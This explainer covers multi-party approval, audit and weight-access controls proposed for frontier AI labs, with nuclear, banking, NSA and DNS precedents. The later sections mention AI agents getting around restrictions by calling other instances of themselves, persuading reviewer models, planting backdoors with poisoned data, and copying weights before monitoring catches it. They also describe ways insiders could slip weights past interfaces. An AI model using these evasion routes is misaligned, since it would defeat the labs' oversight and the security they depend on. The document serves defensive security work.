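# Multi-party approval and audit controls proposed for frontier AI labs

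## The older rules against lone insiders and the proposals that borrow them

Multi-party approval requires two or more authorized people to agree before an action goes ahead. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, and banks apply it to vaults and large payments. They combine it with records that staff cannot quietly alter, checks by outsiders and the vetting of key staff, so that no trusted person can do serious harm alone. Since 2024 several research groups have proposed applying these controls to frontier labs, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of the time.

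The controls guard against insiders, meaning anyone with legitimate access to a lab's systems, from a contractor to the chief executive. Firewalls and passwords do little to stop insiders, who already have logins and plausible reasons to use them.

### What an insider at a lab could misuse

The model behind a chatbot consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the monitoring that the lab builds around its own service. Training is the expensive part. RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those models are now several generations old, but someone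 who steals a model's weights still avoids the cost of training it.

A training run is the computation that produces or updates a model's weights from data. The lab saves copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints. A lab's servers can therefore hold many versions of one model, including some saved before it was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

That later stage is post-training, which shapes how a model behaves. Pre-training, the earlier stage, uses enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, so an outsider can plant material there and hope that the lab collects it. Post-training uses smaller, mostly private datasets that usually only insiders can edit. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think labs probably vet this private data less rigorously than public data. An insider may also be able to read the code that filters out suspicious data,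 and could then write examples that pass the filter.

A lab also controls how a finished model behaves through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before it sees a user's message. Changing these instructions takes no training, so someone with the right access can alter the answers that millions of people get by editing a few lines of text.

People can't spot a colleague's changes by looking through terabytes of numbers, so engineers use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. If two people each record the hash of a finished model, either can recompute it a month later to find out whether someone has swapped the file. Banerjee and Aarne point out that weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare against at that stage. A matching hash also proves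 only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so the check would still pass if an insider had corrupted the model before then.

### The older rules

The best-known form of multi-party approval comes from nuclear forces. In the launch centre of a US Minuteman missile unit, two officers must turn their keys together, and the key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. The two-person rule also covers ordinary maintenance. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. Security engineers call this arrangement a quorum, or M-of-N, where M is the number of approvals required and N is the number of people entitled to give them, so the launch crew is a two-of-two quorum.

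Two-person control protects the country from a rogue officer, but it does not constrain the US president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement.

Banks and company accounts departments rely on records as much as on approvals. Under dual control, two employees must act together, for example because each knows only half of a vault's combination. Separation of duties splits a task so that whoever asks for an action cannot also approve it, carry it out or record it. One clerk enters a supplier's invoice, a second releases the payment and a third compares the bank statement with the ledger. A clerk who invents a supplier must then either find an accomplice or leave a mismatch for the auditor to find. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after it let one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, run both the trading desk and the office that settled and recorded its trades.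 He hid his losses in an error account until they exceeded the bank's capital.

Someone has to check that staff follow such rules, and that person should not depend on the managers under review. US government agencies have inspectors general for this purpose. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has one who reports to Congress as well as to the agency's director. According to the *Semi-Annual Report to Congress, 1 April 2018-30 September 2018* from the NSA's Office of the Inspector General, the office made 620 recommendations in those six months, and management agreed with all of them.

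Vetting lowers the odds that either of the two people is unfit for the job. Under the US Department of Defense's Personnel Reliability Program, officials certify people as fit for nuclear duties before they start and suspend them if their health or conduct later raises doubts.

The approval rule needs vetting and independent audits to back it up. Suppose one employee in a thousand would abuse a certain power. If managers pair staff at random and the two people act independently, the chance that both would abuse it is one in a million. But an insider who plans harm will try to choose the partner, or may be senior enough that the partner signs without looking. Vetting makes a willing partner harder to find, and an independent audit of the records gives the organization a second chance to notice the abuse.

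### The NSA's two-person rule of 2013

Edward Snowden was an NSA contractor in Hawaii who worked as a system administrator, a job that requires very broad access to an organization's computers. In June 2013, journalists began publishing secret documents he had copied. The US Department of Defense Inspector General later reported that a contractor in Hawaii had taken about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

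General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a congressional committee that month that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, as The Washington Times (2013) reported. A few days later he announced on television that a "two-man rule" would limit what any one of them could access. A newspaper account quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) described the rule as a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information. Dale Meyerrose, an expert quoted in Big Think's *Pity The Honest System Administrator*, defended the plan by pointing to the long use of a two-man rule for nuclear weapons.

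Under the rule, an administrator could open or move key information only with another administrator present, and server rooms were to stay locked unless a team of two went in. In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted a press report in which Alexander said that some 15,000 sites needed fixing and that the change would take time.

The NSA took longer than planned to put the rule in place. It was one of 40 measures that the agency adopted after the leak, and Alexander's office wanted all of them in place by June 2015. That month the NSA told the intelligence committees of Congress that it had completed 34. Congress then required an outside audit, and the DoD Inspector General examined seven measures that it considered especially risky to get wrong. Its August 2016 report rated two as effective, two as partly in place and three as ineffective.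 Two-person access to data centres was one of the two partly in place. Staff followed consistent procedures when they authorized people to enter the rooms, but the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on who should manage the keys. The auditors did not choose the four sites by statistical sampling, so the result is weak evidence of how common unlocked racks were across the agency.

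Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the NSA's inspector general still listed two-person access among its significant outstanding recommendations. Defense One (2019) reported the same problem six years after the announcement. The NSA had not finished the work despite a large budget, a recent scandal and scrutiny from Congress, which is a reason to verify a lab's statement that it "has" two-person control.

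Cost explains part of the difficulty. Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, estimated that two-person control can double personnel costs, and argued that the best defence is to have fewer trusted people. Alexander also wanted fewer trusted people, and planned to cut the number of system administrators by 90 percent. The 2016 audit found that the NSA had identified its privileged users, who include system administrators, but had not effectively reduced their number.

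### The proposals for AI labs

Four proposals do most of the work of carrying these rules over to AI. They differ chiefly in the insider they have in mind.

RAND's study of weight theft, led by Sella Nevo, covers only the stealing, copying or imitating of a model. The team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from government and AI companies, and sorted protection into five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, such as disgruntled employees, and the first to include multi-party approval for sensitive handling of the weights. The team warned that SL2 does not address insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks at that level. A lab with sound conventional security could therefore meet SL2 and still be exposed to a single engineer with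 access to the weights.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider more senior people. They ask how a leader or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. A lab's chief executive might take sole control of a model that does not refuse harmful requests and use it for hacking or political strategy. Alternatively, the executive might have a secret loyalty trained into a model, meaning a hidden disposition to advance one person's or group's interests. Every ministry or army that adopted the model would then get the hidden loyalty too.

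The nuclear precedent offers little help against this insider, because it exempts the person at the top. Forethought wants security that holds against "even the most senior insiders". Its measures include assigning different teams to different stages of development, having several people review all code, and storing hashes of finished models in several secure places. Forethought concedes that fine-tuning, which means briefly retraining a model for some purpose, poses a serious difficulty. Technical staff often do it in ordinary research, and any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its rules. Requiring approval for all of it would badly slow the lab's work, while exempting research would leave an opening for the insiders Forethought is worried about.

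Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, examine the models that a lab uses internally. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They argue that the most advanced models will run inside the company first and that some may never be released. Employees who can use such a model have a power that no customer has, and could accumulate influence without anyone outside noticing. The paper also treats an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, as a possible culprit, since it could pursue its own goals while doing the lab's research. They propose rules on who may use an internal model and for what, a technical team to monitor that use, and a board to supervise the decisions.

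They draw their precedents from civilian regulation, mainly of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. They also acknowledge that outsiders know little about how labs use their models internally. Their argument therefore rests on commercial incentives and on forecasts by company heads, and is hard to confirm or refute without access to a lab.

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), address integrity, which RAND expressly set aside. Integrity means that nobody has secretly changed the model, its data or the computers that train and run it. RAND dealt with confidentiality, which means that nobody has stolen or seen the weights. A lab could keep its weights secret and still ship a model that an employee had tampered with. Among other measures, Banerjee and Aarne want multi-party approval before a lab releases a model or alters a training dataset.

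The paper warns about insiders at both ends of the hierarchy. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviewers. Engineers handle the data and the weights directly, and their actions draw less notice than an executive's. The paper rates insiders as moderately likely attackers and foreign states as the most likely, though the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee.

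The evidence for tampering is stronger than the evidence for tampering by insiders. The real case that Banerjee and Aarne give involved an outsider, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that later weakened the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They also cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in models of very different sizes. Those results make it credible that one person with access to training data could do the same. Banerjee and Aarne judged that a full secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for its master without any trigger, was beyond the models available when they wrote, though perhaps not for long.

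### How a lab differs from a missile base

A thief can copy model weights without removing the original, so an inventory check that would reveal a stolen warhead would not reveal the theft. According to Rappler, Alexander said that Snowden's copying had raised no red flags. A lab also cannot recover a model once it has spread, and RAND counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. A control on weights therefore has to act before anyone reads the file. The file's size helps somewhat by making copying easier to monitor.

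A frontier lab, as a private firm, also lacks a state's powers. It can dismiss an employee, sue or call the police, but it cannot search government files on an applicant or bring criminal charges. Banerjee and Aarne argue that most companies lack the expertise federal agencies have built up over decades in defending against foreign intelligence services and insiders. Criminal law may not make up for these limits. US law on economic espionage clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, they write, but to their knowledge no court has tested whether computer-fraud law covers an authorized employee who subverts a model. Congress could order an audit of the NSA's two-person rule, but a chief executive who ignores a lab's own rule answers first to the company's board.

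## Deciding which actions need approval and who may give it

A lab cannot have two people approve everything its staff do, so it first has to list the actions that could cause serious harm. The first recommended practice in Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, a handbook for employers in general, is to know and protect critical assets. For a frontier lab, those assets include the model weights, the training data, the system prompts and the approval software.

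People approve actions, so a lab needs to list what staff can do with each asset as well as the assets themselves. Staff can run, copy, alter or delete a set of model weights, and each action carries a different risk. A lab runs its weights millions of times a day to answer customers, so nobody could approve each answer. It seldom needs to copy them to a new site, and one wrongful copy can do permanent harm.

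### Ranking the actions

The ranking depends mostly on whether the lab could undo an action and whether anyone would notice it. Copying the weights to an outside machine is hard to undo and hard to notice.

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which gives it hidden malicious behaviour. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect with performance tests, but a backdoor can pass those tests. In the hypothetical attack that opens their paper, the company takes about nine months to discover that its coding agent has been planting security flaws in customers' software. Edits to post-training data therefore deserve stricter approval than changes that could only slow a model down. A bad edit to a system prompt is easy to reverse but reaches every user at once, as xAI found in 2025 when someone changed its Grok chatbot's instructions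 without authorization.

Changes to the approval and audit controls themselves belong at the top of the list of actions that need approval, because someone who can add an approver, lower a quorum or switch off a log can then get around the other controls.

Approval cannot protect some valuable things, such as the algorithmic insights discussed in a later RAND report. These are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Between 2012 and 2023, advances of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Engineers carry this knowledge in their heads and can recall it without requesting access, so a lab can only limit how many people learn it.

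The table below is an invented example of a finished list, not any lab's policy. The requester never counts toward the quorum.

| Action | Who asks | Who approves | Quorum | Delay before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the approval rules or the list of approvers | Head of security | Senior staff from several departments and a signer appointed by the board | 3 of 7, including the board's signer | 7 days |
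| Copy full weights to another site | Infrastructure engineer | Weight custodians and security officers | 2 of 8, one from each group | 24 hours |
| Use a model that has had no safety training | Research manager | Safety staff and security officers | 2 of 10, one from each group | 24 hours; access ends after 30 days |
| Add data to post-training | Researcher | Researchers on other teams and data auditors | 2 of 12, one from each group | Until the next scheduled run |
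| Edit the system prompt of a public model | Product engineer | Product and safety staff | 2 of 20, one from each group | 1 hour, then gradual release |
| Fine-tune a small model on isolated machines | Any researcher | Nobody; the system logs the job | None | None |
| Stop a training run or suspend an account | Anyone on call | Nobody beforehand; a reviewer checks the next day | None | None |

The delay gives colleagues time to object and gives an approver who signed under pressure time to report it. Exempting small models is one way to address Forethought's worry that requiring approval for all fine-tuning would cripple research, but it works only while those models are too weak to do much harm.

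One person can stop a run because requiring a quorum would let others block the stop. If stopping needed approval from three of seven people, any five could keep a dangerous run going by refusing.

### The SL5 project's sensitivity levels

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that drafts requirements for the highest of RAND's security levels. It would have the lab assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to critical infrastructure and to "covered models", which are models the lab has designated as capable enough to need this protection.

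The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. People at the two lowest levels sign a standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring. SenL-3 staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 staff must also give notice of travel and acknowledge the dual-authorization rule. SenL-5 adds special protocols for custodians and restrictions that continue after they leave. Only SenL-5 staff may go unescorted into the rooms that house the protected network, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

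Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorize any operation on the weights, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. They ask each lab to define its own list of actions that need two people, with emphasis on covered models and the cryptographic keys that protect them. The dual-authorization rule does not specify the other signer's level or prevent both signers from reporting to the same manager.

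The levels also attach to jobs, so a lab still has to rank its assets. In an informal forum comment, a user called luiscosio described the framework more broadly, as labels for assets such as weights, training data, test sets and deployment settings, with each label tied to rules on access, logging and two-person control. A lab could use the same method to build its list.

The standard is at version 0.1 and aims to have labs ready by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but this does not commit their employers. On current practice, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a generic frontier company based on labs' model documentation, risk reports and employee talks. The model assumes multi-party access for the most sensitive assets. The researchers evidently thought this control was common enough to assume, but a composite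 company can't show which labs have it or how large their quorums are.

### Setting the quorum

As an illustration, if each approver independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of N approvers is corrupt is 1 − 0.99^N. Subtracting the chance that exactly one is corrupt, N × 0.01 × 0.99^(N−1), gives the chance that at least two are.

| Illustrative chance that the pool contains | Pool of 10 | Pool of 50 |
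|---|---|---|
| At least one corrupt approver | about 10% | about 40% |
| At least two | about 0.4% | about 9% |
| At least three | about 0.01% | about 1.4% |

If any two of 50 people may approve an action, there is therefore about a 9 percent chance that the pool includes two people who could defeat the rule together. Requiring three approvers cuts the risk to 1.4 percent, still more than three times the risk with two approvers from a pool of ten. Under these assumptions, shrinking the pool to ten helps more than adding a third approver and takes less of everyone's time.

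The figures describe the worst case, in which corrupt approvers know each other. How the lab chooses the approver for each request matters as much. If a corrupt requester outside the pool needs one approval from 50 people and may pick the approver, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them is willing to collude. If software picks the approver at random, the chance of getting a corrupt one is 1 percent. The requester could defeat this by cancelling and resubmitting until the software picks a willing approver, so the software should keep the same approver on a repeated request and record every cancellation.

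Small pools of approvers can also be harder to reach at night. If each approver independently has a 20 percent chance of being reachable, at least two out of 50 will almost certainly answer, but at least two out of ten will answer only about 62 percent of the time. A lab with a small pool needs a paid on-call rota, or its engineers will soon rely on emergency access.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose control catalogue underlies the SL5 draft, advises organizations to consider rotating dual-authorization duties to reduce collusion. Rotation breaks up long partnerships, but a lab that rotates in many new approvers enlarges the pool of approvers and loses some of the benefit.

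Thiergart and colleagues accept two ways of enforcing a quorum. One is a workflow, which is software that holds back an action until enough approvers have agreed. An administrator who controls the software may be able to skip the check.

Split knowledge enforces the approval rule by dividing the key that unlocks the weights among several custodians. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a quorum of two, a program draws a random straight line whose height at zero is the secret key, and gives each custodian one point on the line. Any two custodians can combine their points to recover the line and the key. One custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any height at zero. A quorum of three uses a parabola, which three points determine. The method is vulnerable once a machine has combined the points and holds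 the whole key, because an insider who controls that machine can copy the key and later use it without the other custodians.

### When approvers are not independent

The percentages above assume that approvers are corrupted independently. If a manager has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, and a subordinate would sign the manager's improper requests half the time, the pair has a 0.5 percent chance of failing. Two independent signers, each with a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, would have a 0.01 percent chance of failing together, so the reporting line makes failure 50 times as likely.

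Many lab employees hold shares in their company, so approvers from a dozen different teams may all gain from releasing a model before the safety tests are complete. That shared stake can sway even honest approvers. A signer without shares would help, though an outsider whom the lab pays has a different financial stake and knows less about the work.

The software may also count one person as two approvers. An engineer with both a personal account and an administrator's account could request an action from one and approve it from the other, and someone who can create accounts could invent a second signer. The system therefore has to count people rather than accounts. A lab can issue each approver a single physical security key in person, and treat the creation of any approver account as a change to the approval rules, which requires a quorum.

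The chief executive is harder to constrain, because he or she can dismiss a signer who refuses and appoint one who agrees. The nuclear two-person rule also leaves this problem unsolved.

Requiring signers from separate reporting lines prevents a manager from using a subordinate as the second signer, but it does not solve the same problem for the chief executive, to whom everyone in the company ultimately reports.

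The lab can go further and give one signature to someone whom only the board may hire, pay or dismiss. The oversight board that Stix and colleagues propose for internal models could also appoint the signer. This would still depend on directors being willing to oppose the chief executive. The signer would also rely on the lab's engineers, who work for the chief executive, to explain what a request does.

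A lab can also bind executives to the rules by giving them no custodian keys and having the software treat a request from the chief executive like any other. Someone with enough authority could still order staff to rewrite the rules, so the sample table requires a board signature and a week's delay for such changes. A lab could freeze all pending requests whenever a signer leaves, so that dismissing someone never speeds up an approval. A determined chief executive could wait out the freeze, but the board would have time to ask why the signer had left.

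Another remedy is disclosure to employees. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* proposes an oversight body for companies that supply AI to police, armies and other coercive arms of government. Each year, the body would tell all of a company's AI employees how many times leadership overrode a finding that the company had broken its own standards. Leaders could still override the body. The yearly count may arrive many months after the harm, and it would restrain a chief executive only if employees were prepared to protest or leave.

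The people who certify the controls can also lack independence. In the SL5 draft, the lab's own chief security officer or a site manager certifies that secure facilities meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### Emergency access

Emergency access, which engineers call "break glass" access, lets someone bypass normal approval in a crisis. Labs have good reason to want it, because a strict quorum would prolong a service failure at night if only one qualified engineer were awake. NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of dual authorization when protecting public safety requires an immediate response.

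The experts RAND interviewed said that even in systems with several layers of access control and encryption, certain people may hold special access to sensitive information, such as all the relevant encryption keys. Some are engineers who keep services running, but others work in legal departments or deal with law enforcement. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many other defences, often reaches material that is hard to reach any other way, and is sometimes held by departments that have little technical skill and are easier to deceive. An attacker who deceived one lawyer with such access could therefore bypass a quorum requirement that would have stopped a senior engineer.

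Much of the access that bypasses the quorum is unnecessary. Court orders and regulators' demands rarely require a response within minutes, so the legal department can use the ordinary quorum. For emergencies, a lab can limit the bypass with an alarm, an expiry time and a review.

An emergency bypass must alert people outside the team as soon as someone uses it, because an insider's colleagues may assume that the action is routine. The access should expire after a fixed time, such as an hour, and the system should then replace any passwords or keys that the person saw. Within a few days, someone who took no part in the incident should compare what the person did with what the emergency required. A review by the manager who ordered the bypass adds little. The lab should also track how often engineers use the bypass, since weekly use means it has become the normal procedure.

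These limits suit actions that the lab can reverse. A lab can therefore let staff use emergency access to restart servers, restore an earlier system prompt or cut off a user, but not to export the weights.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests, nearly all of them legitimate, stop reading them. Attackers exploit the same habit in login systems. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Uber, in which an attacker used social engineering to get past an authentication app. The attacker repeatedly sent login requests to a contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one.

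Approver fatigue shows up in the approval record. The simplest sign is a very short time between opening a request and approving it. Nobody can read a 400-line change to training code in eight seconds, so a median time of eight seconds means the second signature adds almost nothing. Auditors should also compare times within each day, because a weekly average can hide an approver who rushes through forty requests in the last ten minutes before leaving.

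The refusal rate is harder to interpret, because an approver who has never refused a request may be careless or may have careful colleagues. If 2 percent of requests deserved refusal, for example, a careful approver would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 300 requests without refusing any, so a clean record of that length would be suspicious. In practice, nobody knows the true share of bad requests. A lab can instead plant test requests that any attentive approver should refuse, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray screens that their staff watch. The share of planted requests that an approver catches measures attention directly.

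The most reliable way to keep approvers from clicking through requests unread is to ask for fewer approvals. Requiring approval only for rare and dangerous actions, rather than for every change to a shared file, leaves them time to read each request. Thiergart and colleagues similarly allow a lab to have people review only a sample of the incoming data that automated filters flag as possibly malicious. Whether it reviews a sample or all of the data depends on its capacity and the filters' false alarm rate, and a sample must be large enough to test the filters.

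### Requests from AI agents

AI agents now write code and run experiments inside labs, so some approval requests come from software. Several groups treat agents as a separate threat. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as threats alongside states, terrorists and human insiders. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a rogue human or AI model could manipulate the training of later models by corrupting the training code, the data or the AI-based evaluators that check the results. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned models a distinct form of insider threat but leave measures specific to them for later versions of the standard.

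The immediate difficulty is the volume of requests. If 1,000 agents each made five requests a day and two people each spent two minutes on every request, the lab would need about 42 people working full-time on approvals. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a generic company that relies mainly on AI monitors to read the agents' activity, while people review roughly thirty summaries a week.

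The SL5 draft avoids many approval requests by letting agents run experiments without full human review in confined environments with few privileges. Code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs where the weights are. Approval applies when code moves between these two areas, which happens much less often than experiments do.

Monitoring after the fact cannot replace approval for irreversible actions. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a monitoring model covered about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, with a review delay of 30 minutes. An unrestricted connection of ten gigabits per second carries a terabyte in under 14 minutes, so a person or an AI could steal a terabyte of model weights before the review.

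An AI model acting as the second signer could read every line of every request at any hour and would not risk its career by refusing the chief executive, but its independence is doubtful. Two copies of one model share the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes and would share any backdoor. OpenAI's monitor has caught agents trying to get around restrictions, in some cases by calling other instances of the same model. An agent could also write its request to persuade the model that reviews it. Anyone who can retrain the reviewing model or edit its instructions can change what it approves. A model from another company would be less closely related, though both may have been trained on much of the same public text.

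A cautious lab can let an AI model refuse or flag requests without counting its agreement toward the quorum. A wrong or corrupt model can then delay work, and people can overrule it on the record, but it cannot supply a missing approval. This keeps most of the benefit of using a model, because its thoroughness helps mainly in finding reasons to refuse.

Agents also give one person a new way to both request and approve an action. If an engineer starts an agent that asks permission to copy a checkpoint, the engineer can approve the request, and the software will treat the agent and the engineer as two separate parties. To prevent this, the system has to record each agent's request under the name of the person who started it and bar that person from approving it. If the agent starts other agents, the system has to trace their requests to the same person.

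The person in charge of an AI agent answers for what it does, as a manager answers for a task given to a subordinate, because the lab cannot discipline a model and a court cannot try one. When that person leaves the lab, someone else must formally take over the agent, or it should lose its access. If a lab lets a model approve minor requests by itself, whoever set the limits on what it may approve is responsible, and raising those limits should require a quorum of people.

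## Approving access to model weights

Requiring a second person's approval protects model weights only if nobody can reach them another way. A lab therefore has to keep its copies in a few places, reduce the number of people who can reach them, and have staff do ordinary work through software that doesn't give them access to the weight files. Approvals are then needed only for exceptions, and a limit on outgoing data slows an insider who gets past the other controls.

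This scheme comes largely from RAND's 2024 study, which lists controls for each of its five security levels. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access lists and a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; physical security keys; searches for stray copies |
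| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few central stores; narrow interfaces; multi-party authorization; caps on the number of people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the interface code |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; keys with no recovery route |

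RAND offers these lists to help security teams judge their own systems, not as a compliance standard. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. About the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. In 2024, RAND believed nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Gathering the copies

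At SL2, a researcher may copy the weights to another server if the same protections apply there. At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few centrally managed stores, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and staff cannot create more. The lab does not run less secure work on the machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys, and it does not share those machines with other companies, as cloud customers commonly do.

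A lab that wants to require approval for access to model weights has to start by finding the existing copies. A training run that saves a checkpoint every six hours for 90 days produces 360 of them, and the last few dozen may be nearly as capable as the finished model. There may also be backups and copies on test machines or at partner companies. Searching for known hashes will find exact duplicates but miss compressed or lower-precision copies, so the lab should also look for unusually large files.

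RAND suggests adding a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has a reason to use. Opening the fake copy sets off an alarm. Decoys work against insiders only if most staff don't know where they are, and many of RAND's experts thought them ineffective.

Controlling access is harder when a lab rents its computers. At SL4 the weights must sit in a setup that is physically separate from the outside world, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide this. A lab that trains in a cloud company's data centre also has to consider that company's staff, who may have physical access to the machines without appearing on the lab's access list.

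### How many people need access

At SL3, RAND caps the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code against the weights through a channel that limits output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Each person has to renew their access periodically.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights, and this was one of their main disagreements. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the lab cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need to examine the weights closely, and most of them could not do their jobs if a lab authorized only 20 people.

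Part of the dispute depends on what counts as access. RAND's caps would let up to 170 people reach the weights in some form, if no one belonged to two groups, but only 20 could make a full copy. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, because a person who can use the weights without being able to copy them adds less risk. Someone judging a lab should therefore count the people who could leave with a complete copy, including the administrators who run the storage system, separately from those who can use the model.

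### Making ordinary work go through a narrow interface

At SL3, even authorized users are not allowed to read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND describes three acceptable arrangements.

The most restrictive option offers a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers can send text and receive text. Researchers who fine-tune the model get two more functions, which their code can call. One takes numbers that represent text and returns the model's raw outputs. The other takes corrections, which the training process uses to adjust the weights inside the protected system.

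The reviewers have to look for indirect ways of reading the weights file. If a function returns one weight at a time, an engineer could call it in a loop until it had returned every weight. If researchers can supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's answers during training, an engineer could write one whose "score" contains some of the weights.

A more flexible arrangement lets researchers run any code on a secure server but limits how much data can leave it. RAND gives the example of a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, which is ample for a person reading results on a screen. It also suggests giving each researcher a monthly output quota of one gigabyte and limiting the number of accounts, for example to 50.

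For work that needs complete freedom, RAND proposes a room whose network has no outside connections. Engineers may run anything there and see unlimited output, but nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. This costs more and is hard to expand to a large staff.

Any of the three would disrupt existing work. RAND noted that many common workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside), give the user full access to the weights and so fail the test. If a lab exempts these tools, their users keep the full access that the interface was meant to prevent.

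The interface also fails to protect the weights if one person can change its code, because an insider could add a line that sends them out with the normal results. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code and, at SL4, that at least 24 hours pass between proposal and approval. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.

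### Approving the exceptions

Once the interface handles daily work, the remaining requests are few enough for people to read. The most serious are requests for a full copy of the weights, for example to equip a new data centre. RAND wants several people to approve each of these, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies, all of which stay within the access controls, and the system records the transfer.

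A useful request specifies the checkpoint's hash, the destination, the reason, the number of copies and when permission expires. The software should then release only that file, and only to that destination. If approval just opens the storage system for an hour, the engineer can take a different model from the one the approvers discussed. A lab can enforce this by having its key system withhold the encryption key until the approvals are complete.

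RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the second approval. It names three common bypasses: a "force" option in the software, direct access to the files the software is supposed to guard, and known security flaws. A reviewer can test for them by giving a skilled engineer an ordinary employee's login, then an administrator's, and asking the engineer to copy a dummy file with the same protections as the weights without the second approval.

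Approval rules are harder to apply to the servers that run the model for customers, because these load the weights automatically. An administrator who can log in to one of these servers may be able to read the weights from its memory, where they are unencrypted while the model runs. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the remedy, in which the processor keeps the decryption key inside a protected area and runs only code that the lab has audited and signed in advance. That code can return the model's answers but cannot output the weights or the key. In 2024, RAND described the technique as not yet ready for production, and the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against someone who could physically tamper with the hardware.

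At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone, whatever their rank. There is also no backup way to recover a lost key, so if the custodians lose it, they lose the data it protects. This removes the type of special access that RAND's experts had warned about, but a lab could destroy a very expensive model by mistake. A quorum reduces that risk. If any three of seven key shares can open the file, the lab can lose four and still open it without a separate recovery route.

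### The closest digital precedent

The domain name system (DNS) translates internet names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of computers. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can check that nobody has forged the answers. The chain of signatures leads back to a single key for the root, the top level of the system. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the root, protects this key with a public ceremony.

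The key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can sign data without revealing the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the device and a quorum to remain present while it is active. All seven come from outside the organizations that run the root. They activate the device with smartcards that all have the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from the custody of the cards and the presence of the officers.

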